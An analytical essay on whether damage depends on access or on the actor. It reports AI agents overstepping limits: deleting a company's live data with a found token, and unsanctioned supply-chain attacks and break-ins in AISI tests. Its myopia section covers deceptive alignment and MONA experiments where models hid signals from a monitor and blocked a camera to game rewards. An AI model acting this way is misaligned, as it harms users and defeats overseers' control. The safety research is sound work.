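CrowdStrike's accident probably came fairly close to the most damage someone could do by sending only pattern files. The crash disabled each affected machine completely, although a file left available for longer than 78 minutes could have reached more machines. Someone who could also rewrite the sensor could have done far more damage, so whether the accident was close to the worst case depends on how narrowly one defines the access point.

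The SolarWinds intruders were skilled but deliberately did far less damage than their access allowed. They could probably have destroyed data at thousands of organisations, but they wanted information and needed to stay hidden. For most customers who received the compromised update, a clumsy attack or a faulty update that crashed their systems might have been worse. An actor's goals can therefore reduce damage as well as increase it.

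These cases suggest that the actor matters less when an access point allows only a few kinds of action. A person who can send only alerts can do harm only by sending a wrong one or failing to send a needed one, and a careless person can do either. A person who can run any code on a machine has far more options, and is unlikely to take most of the worst ones by mistake.

### The cases side by side

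| Case | Access point | Actor | Intent | Reach | Depth | Time to stop | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Pattern files that a Windows kernel driver reads | Engineers | Protect customers | 8.5 million devices | Complete crash | 78 minutes until withdrawal | About 99% of sensors back after ten days |
| Knight, 2012 | Router connected to the exchanges | Obsolete code that a technician missed | Fill customers' orders | 154 stocks, with one firm's money | Loss of over $460 million | About 45 minutes | Lasting loss |
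| Hawaii, 2018 | Statewide alerting program | Duty officer | Warn the public | Over 1.5 million people | Fear, and 911 calls that failed | 38 minutes | Correction ended the false belief |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Token with full rights at a hosting company | AI coding agent | Finish a routine job | One company and its customers | Loss of live data and usable backups | Deletion finished in nine seconds | Host recovered the data, after more than 30 hours |
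| NotPetya, 2017 | Updates to Ukrainian accounting software | Russian military, according to Britain and the US | Destabilise Ukraine | Companies worldwide | Unreadable files | Minutes to cross a network, with no clear end | Rebuilding from surviving copies |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Updates to network-monitoring software | Russian Foreign Intelligence Service | Spy | Nearly 18,000 customers received it, about 100 companies and nine agencies pursued | Secret access to networks | Almost nine months | Victims could remove the intruders but not recover secrets |

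The accidents did great damage even though nobody meant harm, and an accident could reach further than an attack. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million devices, while the SolarWinds intruders pursued only about 100 organisations. But in both hostile cases the attackers first had to break into a supplier, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers, Knight's router and the Hawaii officer already had the access they used. A table of accidents and successful attacks omits everyone who tried to gain such access and failed.

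Six cases chosen for their prominence are also far too few to show how much of the damage came from access and how much from the actor. A better method is to give different actors the same access many times and record what they do. This is much easier with AI models than with people.

### AI models with the same access

The attacks on M.E.Doc and SolarWinds were *supply-chain attacks*, meaning attacks on software that other organisations rely on. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which reports how often models carried out such attacks without being asked. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity exercise in which other language models simulated every system, so no action had any real effect. The testers had switched off the filters that normally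 block such activity.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The models had similar access, so the difference in rates is evidence that the actor matters.

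It is unclear which quality of the actor produced the difference. A model must be both willing and able to complete an attack, so Sol may have started more attacks than it finished. The test measured how often attacks happened, not how much damage they would have done.

AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. If Astra attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the result would be weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a warning from AISI that other models had wrongly called real environments simulated before taking unauthorised actions in them.

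The instructions also made a large difference. Gooding reports that in AISI's tests, Astra attempted such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't address internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they prohibited it. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

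OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that led to the deletion at PocketOS.

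OpenAI was testing its own product, but both sets of results could be right, since Astra may behave better on ordinary tasks and worse on difficult security exercises. Either way, two models with similar access behaved differently, although these tests don't show which would do more damage in general use.

AISI had also seen a difference between models in an earlier set of 122 test runs with access to the real internet. It found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and Sol for two in a single run. If each run involved only one model, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). If the two models were equally prone to this and had the same tasks, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

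Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers deliberately provided internet access and did not tell the models to avoid it. The testers were also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The results are therefore better evidence of a difference in the models' behavior than of what either model was trying to do.

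### Capability as a way of gaining access

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test got into outside systems that nobody had given them access to. Such incidents make it hard to hold access fixed, because a capable actor may start at one access point and act from another.

AISI's newest test measures this more directly. For it, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way to break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. Sol failed in every attempt. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

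A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur does not say in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* whether Sol had the same advantage. If it did, the result is very strong evidence against the claim about actors, because models with the same starting access went from never succeeding to always succeeding. If it did not, some of the difference may come from access.

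AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should help separate a model's ability to gain access from what it can do afterwards.

The models had their safeguards disabled. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not show they could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

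*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a smaller difference on a wider range of tasks. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38 per cent), and Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). Neither solved any of the seven hardest, so Astra's greater capability did not overcome every defence.

Miller and Shapiro's arrangement-only bound holds only if the system enforces its rules, since an intruder who finds a flaw in the enforcement can exceed it. The true ceiling includes whatever such flaws allow. Nobody knows all of them in advance, so an estimate of the ceiling depends on how capable the actors that tested it were. AISI had planted no route through Zero Energy, and a tester who had tried only Sol might have concluded that the network was safe from that starting position.

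A capable actor can also keep its access after the owner repairs the original weakness. GAO describes intruders, probably affiliates of the Chinese government, who broke into Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers and gave themselves greater rights and a way to return that still worked after the repair. Someone who makes a mistake does not try to preserve its effects in this way. After Hawaii's agency corrected its alert, no one was trying to keep people believing it.

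*The HAL dilemma* (Brookings, 2025) defends something close to the claim about actors, arguing that AI systems can do great harm without malice by pursuing exactly the objectives people give them. But it makes an exception for trading controls that stop unusual activity, because an AI agent, unlike the simple algorithms behind earlier market crashes, might learn to avoid triggering them. The paper offers no test of this, but the exception seems reasonable, since a capable agent might deliberately stay below a trading limit, which Power Peg could not do.

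### What remains of the claim about actors

Even when access is fixed, an actor's intelligence and goals can add substantially to the damage. NotPetya spread to machines that a faulty accounting update would almost certainly not have touched, and the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for months because they wanted to spy. In the AI tests, models with similar access also differed greatly, though mostly in how often they attacked or broke in and not in the damage that followed.

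A weaker version of the claim is much more defensible. A well-meaning mistake can do about as much damage as an attack if the access point allows only a few kinds of action and the actor cannot use it to gain further access. Hawaii's alerting program and CrowdStrike's pattern files roughly meet both conditions. An update that can carry any code does not, nor does a token with full rights to a company's hosting account.

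Whether the second condition holds depends on the actor as well as the system. A restriction that kept Sol from going further might not stop Astra, so a system's owner cannot check the condition once and assume it will hold for later models. Reducing what an action can reach still limits the damage from a mistake, but it limits the damage from an attack only if the attacker cannot get around the restriction.

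## Why short-sighted or goal-less AI has been thought safe

A model that can get around a restriction is much less worrying if it has nothing to gain by doing so. For this reason, several AI safety researchers have proposed very capable systems that pursue only their current task, or that have no goals.

Some people have thought short-sighted or goal-less AI safe because it would have little reason to seek power. Whatever a system is trying to do, it can usually do more of it with money, computers and nobody able to switch it off, so it may seek these things even if its goal sounds harmless. But gaining power usually takes time and means giving something up at the start. A system that gives no weight to the future would not do that, and a system that pursues nothing would have no use for the power. If this is right, developers would not need to write down a perfect goal for a powerful AI,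 which nobody knows how to do. Limiting how far ahead the system looks would remove much of the danger even if its goal were slightly wrong.

### Deceptive alignment

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its behaviour scores better. The score depends only on behaviour, and two systems with very different goals can behave the same way. In *deceptive alignment*, a system has a goal its developers did not intend, and it behaves well during training to keep them from changing that goal before the system can act on it.

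Suppose developers reward a travel assistant for booking the cheapest flights, but training has left it with a preference for one airline. Whenever it books a more expensive flight with that airline, its score falls and training weakens the preference. If the assistant cares which airline people fly with next year, it does better to book the cheapest flights during training and act on its preference afterwards. If it cares only about today's booking, it books its favourite airline, and the developers can see that something is wrong.

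In 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used this difference to argue for optimism. He thought there could be a simple, natural kind of short-sighted system that was powerful enough to be useful but never had a reason to deceive anyone. Such a system could still reason about the future. For example, it could imitate the answer a careful adviser would give about a twenty-year plan, while aiming only to match the adviser on that one question.

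Critics replied that a system able to imitate such an adviser must be able to reason about distant consequences, and might easily come to pursue long-term goals of its own. Hubinger agreed that this could happen by default, but didn't think it was inevitable. He thought the hardest part would be training a system that was really short-sighted in this way.

### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the difficulties of this approach, illustrates the argument with a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive system does, so the safe agent is the one that always presses it.

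If *w* is the weight an agent gives to the next episode compared with this one, pressing the button is worth

1 − 10*w*

which is positive only when *w* is less than 0.1. A completely myopic agent has a weight of zero and always presses. Over ten episodes it gains 10 points and loses 90, ending with −80, while an agent that never presses ends with zero. In this example, even a small interest in the future is enough to change the agent's behaviour.

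The essay also describes ways an agent with a weight of zero might leave the button alone. For example, it might reason that the agent in the previous episode thought exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets zero. Refraining then looks 9 points better, even to an agent that cares only about the present episode.

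An agent might also be unsure what time it is. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past that step has a selfish, short-sighted reason not to press it. Similarly, a system that cannot tell whether it is in training or in real use might behave deceptively just in case.

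The simplest exception is an agent whose short-sighted goal is not to press the button. Myopia limits how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes, but not which outcomes it cares about.

Myopia also does not make an agent competent. In another of the essay's examples, an agent that is trying to imitate people sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips. The agent deceives nobody, but it is mistaken about what people do. The essay suggests only that myopia may help with what a system is trying to do.

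### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

In *myopic training*, developers reward a system only for what happens within a limited period. A system has *myopic cognition* if it gives no weight to anything after that period. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition, much as paying people by the day does not stop them from saving for retirement.

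Training that rewards only today's bookings could still lead the travel assistant to care about later ones. The assistant scores badly while it acts on its preference for one airline. If it began to care about next year's flights, it would hide the preference and its score would rise. Training could also raise the score by removing the preference, which is what the developers want. Nobody knows how to predict which of these changes training would make.

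The length of the period matters as well. With *per-episode* myopia, a system can still plan within an episode. A coding agent whose episode is a working day of 200 commands could use the first hour to disable a check that would have lowered its score in the last hour. With *per-step* myopia, developers reward each command separately, so training does not reward the agent for preparing for later commands.

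### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, gave a mathematical argument for a per-episode design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which combines a short-sighted agent with a sealed room. They were worried about an agent so capable that it could seize control of its own reward and remove anyone who might interfere.

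The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen. At each step, the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. The door stays locked during an episode. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 60 the agent persuades the operator to go out and gain power on its behalf. The agent loses up to 40 points from the remaining steps, and the operator acts outside too late to change the rewards for the first 60. Since the agent maximizes only the points from this episode, power in the outside world is useless to it.

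The argument needs both the room and the short-sightedness. Even a short-sighted agent, if connected to the internet, could break into the computer that records its rewards before the episode ended, so it would have a reason to seek outside power. An agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would raise its rewards in those episodes. Even in this idealised design, myopia is safe only when the agent's access to the outside world is severely restricted.

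The agent must also believe that outside power is useless, and it has to learn how the world works from experience. It might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator gave. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if it believes its reward is the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later.

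Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to represent what happens during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* units of memory starts with a weight proportional to

*β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where 0 < *β* < 1

If *β* is one half, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. A model in which outside events can affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so the researchers assume it needs more memory. From this and some other assumptions, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only harmless models approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero.

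This result covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still gives only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. No real computer could run the agent, because running it would require simulating the entire world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the assumption about memory is also thin. The researchers compared ten agents trained on games and simulated robots and found that larger environments tended to need larger networks, but they don't claim this settles the matter.

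In their proposal, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises during an episode, the computer's memory is erased and the whole apparatus explodes. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

The theorem rules out an agent seeking power in the outside world, but it does not rule out wrong answers. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it is rewarded for being correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues do not consider a deceptive answer dangerous, because people who discover the fault can adjust the system and try again.

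That seems reasonable for a proposed proof, which people can take their time checking, but less reasonable for a file that someone installs on millions of computers the same afternoon. The room keeps the agent away from powerful access points, but the theorem does not cover an accident that happens when a person carries the agent's answer to one of them.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a per-step method that works with ordinary neural networks. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, because people may not recognise what the early steps are for.

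MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards later

whereas MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, who can be a person or another program, must make the forecast without seeing what the agent later achieves. The agent can therefore learn to make long-term plans, but only ones that look good to the overseer in advance.

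For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so an easy set and a thorough set both get 0.9. The agent's program would then score 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is 1.9 rather than 1.5. Under MONA, the agent gets 0.9 for writing either set, so it has no incentive to choose the easy one.

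#### The experiments

The team's first experiment used this task with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In all ten runs, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but better on the thorough set. The model tried the hack under both methods but learned it only under ordinary training.

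In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left very little to spare. The monitor didn't detect the hidden signal. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

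The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent could earn two points by first obstructing the camera's view. Agents trained to look several steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera, and the fully short-sighted agent did not.

These are small tests that the team designed to produce reward hacking, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They show that the method can work, but not how often it would work in a long, realistic task.

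#### Ngo's objection

The approval is also the method's main weakness. Richard Ngo questioned this kind of training in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues cite. If an overseer rewards actions for their likely long-term effects, a system can earn approval by learning to predict those effects and aim for them. Suppose a manager approves new software features based on how many customers she expects them to bring in next year. A system that learns to aim for more customers next year will earn her approval, even though developers reward it one step at a time.

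*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts another of Ngo's examples, in which an AI plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve, but one who doesn't read it cannot judge how the novel would affect its readers.

MONA answers part of this objection, because a system gains nothing from a long-term scheme unless the overseer can see why the scheme's first step is useful. But Farquhar and colleagues agree that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

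A variation on the loan experiment also showed that the overseer does have to judge in advance. It based approval on the decision an unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the hack returned.

#### What one step can do

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each expected test and prints the right answer without solving the problem. MONA also does not guarantee that multi-step hacks will never happen, because a step that sets one up may look good on its own. The agent also will not learn very good plans that its overseer cannot understand. The team doesn't recommend the method for current systems.

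Farquhar and colleagues say that a step must be small enough, with some margin, that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it. Their examples of natural steps are a single turn of conversation and a single web request. One web request deleted PocketOS's live database, so a step of one web request would have been too large for an agent with that token.

MONA therefore does not rule out accidents at a powerful access point. It assumes that the designers have already made each step small enough. The paper also discusses limiting what an agent can do, for example by preventing it from permanently deleting a file. It calls this precaution sensible but hard to apply to general-purpose agents, which can usually bring about the same result in many ways.

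### Scientist AI

BoMAI and MONA are still agents that choose actions to earn rewards. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system without an agent at its centre. Their *Scientist AI* would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would output probabilities and explanations, such as a 3 per cent chance that a drug causes liver damage, with the reasons.

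Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can understand agents without being one, as a historian can explain a conqueror's plans without wanting to conquer anything. If so, people could get much of the benefit of a very intelligent system that has no reason to deceive them or resist being switched off. They also expect the design to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and the extra power should bring it closer to that solution.

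The Scientist AI paper suggests three uses for the system: helping human scientists, helping to develop more advanced AI safely, and acting as a *guardrail* on AI agents. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was acceptably low. In addition to building AI without goals, the paper mentions reducing the risk from agents by narrowing their knowledge, limiting their scope of action and shortening their planning.

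#### Keeping goals out of the Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in more detail. The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals. The first is that the data distinguish facts from things people have said. If a website claims that a medicine is safe, the Predictor learns that the website made this claim, and has to work out separately whether the medicine is safe. The Predictor should then treat people's goals and lies as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy.

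The second is *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail causes a panic that makes the bank fail. A system rewarded for such forecasts could learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for influencing events.

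Ordinary program code, called a scaffold, controls how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm. It then compares the logarithm of the odds of harm with and without the answer. If a harm has a 1 per cent chance without the answer and a 5 per cent chance with it, the odds rise by a factor of about 5.2, which has a natural logarithm of about 1.65. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

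The guardrail checks the Predictor's answers with the Predictor itself, so a dishonest Predictor could approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce one, because to be dangerous it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible Predictors, and training doesn't directly reward them.

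Suppose, as a simplified example, that hiding a harmful plan takes 20 particular errors, each with an independent one in ten chance of occurring. The chance of all 20 occurring is one in a hundred billion billion. The chance could be much higher if the errors have a common cause, so the real argument needs assumptions about training. Bengio and colleagues prove their result only under such assumptions, and they have not yet given a complete method for preparing the data.

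The same reasoning gives little protection against a harm that needs only one error, which would have a one in ten chance in the illustration. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many coordinated errors. They explicitly leave out honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and they also leave out deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor by people.

#### Who acts on the predictions

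The Predictor does not act in the outside world, but it can be part of a system that does. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on building safety into AI systems, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the patch's likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent installed it. The paper treats this estimate as one of several safeguards, including independent verification and operational controls on the rest of the system.

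In this arrangement, the Predictor's estimate can determine whether the patch reaches every machine the agent can update. If the Predictor has too little data about an unusual driver, its honest estimate of the chance that the patch will crash those machines may be too low. The 2026 safety argument does not cover that error, although the other controls might catch it.

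## What the cases imply for myopic and goal-less AI

A system that has no reason to deceive anyone can still approve a bad patch for every machine it updates. The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight and in Hawaii therefore seem to support a simple argument against trusting an AI only because it is short-sighted or has no goals:

1. At some access points, a single action can do great harm.
2. Making an AI myopic, or removing its goals, does not change its access.
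3. Myopic and goal-less systems still make mistakes.
4. People will give some of these systems access to such points.
5. So an AI is not safe merely because it is myopic or has no goals.

A myopic or goal-less system may still be much safer than one with long-term goals, and the argument depends on people connecting such systems to something important.

### How much one action can do

CrowdStrike's outage began with one file, and Hawaii's false alarm began with one officer's alert. Knight fits this pattern less well because its loss came from millions of trades, but those trades all followed from one server that a technician missed.

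These accidents did great harm by ordinary standards, but none came close to what the people who propose myopic or goal-less AI mainly worry about, which is an AI permanently taking power from humanity. Someone could accept that one action can cost billions of dollars and still think that a minor problem by comparison.

### Access and goals as separate properties

AI researchers already distinguish what a system can do from what its surroundings let it do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines a system's *affordances* as the resources and opportunities around it that let it affect the world, such as an internet connection, a robot arm or a large number of users.

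A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do if it had the right affordances, and its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with the ones it has now. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has only the absolute capability. *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and whatever else the system could do by first obtaining more affordances itself. Deleting PocketOS's live database was a reachable capability of the coding agent from the start of the job, and became a contextual one once the agent found the token.

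Myopia and a lack of goals concern a system's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. If PocketOS had given a myopic agent the same files, the token would have been in the same place with the same rights.

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, since a company could connect a weak model to everything or keep a strong one in storage. But they expect the two to become linked in very capable systems, which thieves are more likely to steal and which may be able to copy themselves elsewhere. In one of their examples, a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal might persuade them to connect it to the internet. AISI's newer models broke into a network that an older one could not, which is some evidence for this link. So myopia might change how much access a system gains for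 itself, though not how much people give it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) similarly distinguishes an agent's *efficacy*, or how much it can affect its environment, from its *goal complexity*, or how complicated a goal it can pursue. An AI adviser that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars, even if both pick the same shares.

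The efficacy scale runs from 0 to 5 and combines an agent's control over its environment with how much that environment matters to people. An agent with little control scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to act on its output, and 3 if it acts directly on physical objects. An agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as critical infrastructure, scores 5.

Efficacy and goal complexity can differ in principle, but in the paper's four examples they mostly rise together:

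| System | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 |

Knight's obsolete router code shows the difference better, because it had at most a very simple goal and still lost more than $460 million. The code is hard to score because it acted directly on stock exchanges, with no person in between and no physical objects involved, so it does not clearly belong in any of the three kinds of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that adding speed, scale and reversibility might improve the scores. Speed and scale would distinguish the router from a harmless program.

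### Errors without goals

In October 2025 an AI system that searches camera pictures for guns flagged a student holding a bag of crisps at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, school officials saw the mistake and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police came anyway. Four students have sued, alleging that at least six patrol cars arrived and that officers handcuffed and searched them.

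The detector presumably only sorts images, so it is about as close to a goal-less AI as anything in common use. Its mistake mattered because an alert could bring armed police. An official inquiry found a failure in how the school had delegated authority. It also found that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

Better instructions can help when an AI does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, the danger Brookings stresses. They would not have helped with the gun detector, or with Knight's router, which was given genuine customer orders.

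They did not help an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde either. In February 2026 it sent a stranger everything it had by mistake, about $250,000 by its own account, instead of a small tip in cryptocurrency. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reports that the bot's creator had told it to "make no mistakes" and that it had been running for no more than three days. A $100 limit on each payment would have kept the loss to $100.

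Lobstar Wilde was an ordinary agent, not one designed to be myopic. Neither MONA nor Scientist AI seems to be in wide use, so there is little evidence of how often they would make mistakes in real work. Myopic training might prevent some mistakes, as it seems to have done in MONA's programming experiment. But the argument here assumes only that some errors remain, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave honest mistakes out of their safety argument for Scientist AI.

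### Where AI systems already act

Trading is the clearest evidence that people will give AI systems consequential access, because brokers publish what they allow. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents that can buy and sell shares without approval for each order. Coinbase and SoFi launched their own versions in June. By early July, Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to The Information, or about one for every 400 customers. Many of the people who opened them seemed to be experimenting, and some used the agents more for research than for trading.

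These agents have far less access than Knight's router had, because each can trade only with the money its owner puts in a separate account. But Robinhood, which does not supervise or audit the agents, warns that their strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

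Many small accounts could do more damage if their agents made the same mistake together. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that seven members of Congress raised this possibility with the SEC in June. Agents trained on similar data might all choose the same trades and make prices swing more. If each of the 70,000 accounts held $2,000, they would hold $140 million in total, very little compared with the whole stock market but enough to move a small company's share price. Scharre had the same worry about identical copies of a weapon, though in trading it is so far only a worry.

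The AI tool Kiro was already changing live infrastructure at Amazon in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the reported second outage, which Amazon disputes, involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

There is less public evidence about security operations. By 2024, CrowdStrike's sensor, which can block programs on millions of computers, included machine-learning models. Those models presumably classify inputs without pursuing goals, so goal-less AI may have had a powerful access point in security operations for some time.

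Most public warning agencies do not let their staff use generative AI, according to Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, though experts think many staff use it anyway. In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic about the risk from a hurricane, did not notice that it was wrong, and published it. The chatbot could not publish anything itself, but that did not protect the public.

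People therefore already let AI systems act on things that matter, mostly at access points where one system can do limited damage or where a person stands between the system and its effects. It seems likely that they will also connect myopic or goal-less systems to the most powerful access points, since an accurate and tireless system would often be most useful there, but this is still a forecast.

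### Splitting the expected harm

The harm to expect from an AI in a year has two parts:

expected harm = harm from errors + harm from pursuing a goal

Making a system myopic or removing its goals is meant to shrink the second part, and how much that helps depends on how large the first part is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI takes one million actions a year. It makes a harmful error once in 100,000 actions, or ten times a year, and each error does a tenth of the worst damage possible from the AI's access point. Once in ten million actions, or once every ten years, it deliberately does harm in pursuit of a goal and causes the worst damage possible. The worst possible damage is $10,000 if the AI works in a test environment and $100 million if it works in a live system.

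| Expected harm per year | Test environment | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| From errors | $10,000 | $100 million |
| From pursuing a goal | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $11,000 | $110 million |
| Total if the AI has no goals | $10,000 | $100 million |

Removing the AI's goals cuts the total by about 9 per cent in both the live system and the test environment. Moving the AI from the live system to the test environment cuts it by 99.99 per cent, whether or not the AI has goals.

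Different numbers can reverse this. If each error did only a thousandth of the possible damage, errors in the live system would cost $1 million a year, and removing the goals would eliminate 91 per cent of the total cost. An alerting program is closer to the first set of numbers, and a token with full rights to a company's hosting account may be closer to the second.

The error rate could fall too. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions, a newer model failed about a thirtieth as often as an older one. At a thirtieth of the error rate, the live system's $100 million in damage from errors would fall to about $3.3 million, less than the $10 million from pursuing a goal. So as AI systems become more reliable, their goals may account for more of the remaining danger.

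The table also assumes that the AI stays where its owners put it. Suppose one in ten deliberate attempts in the test environment reaches the live system. One such breach every hundred years, at $100 million each, would add $1 million to the expected annual harm. Errors in the test environment would still cost $10,000 a year, so removing the AI's goals would now eliminate about 99 per cent of the harm there. So if a capable AI can escape its restrictions, its goals matter most where its owners have given it little access.

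A fixed error rate is the least realistic assumption, because the owners would probably change something after the first $10 million mistake, before the AI could make nine more.

### Replies in defence of myopia

The people who propose these designs could fairly say that they never promised protection from accidents, and the limits they state in their papers support that claim.

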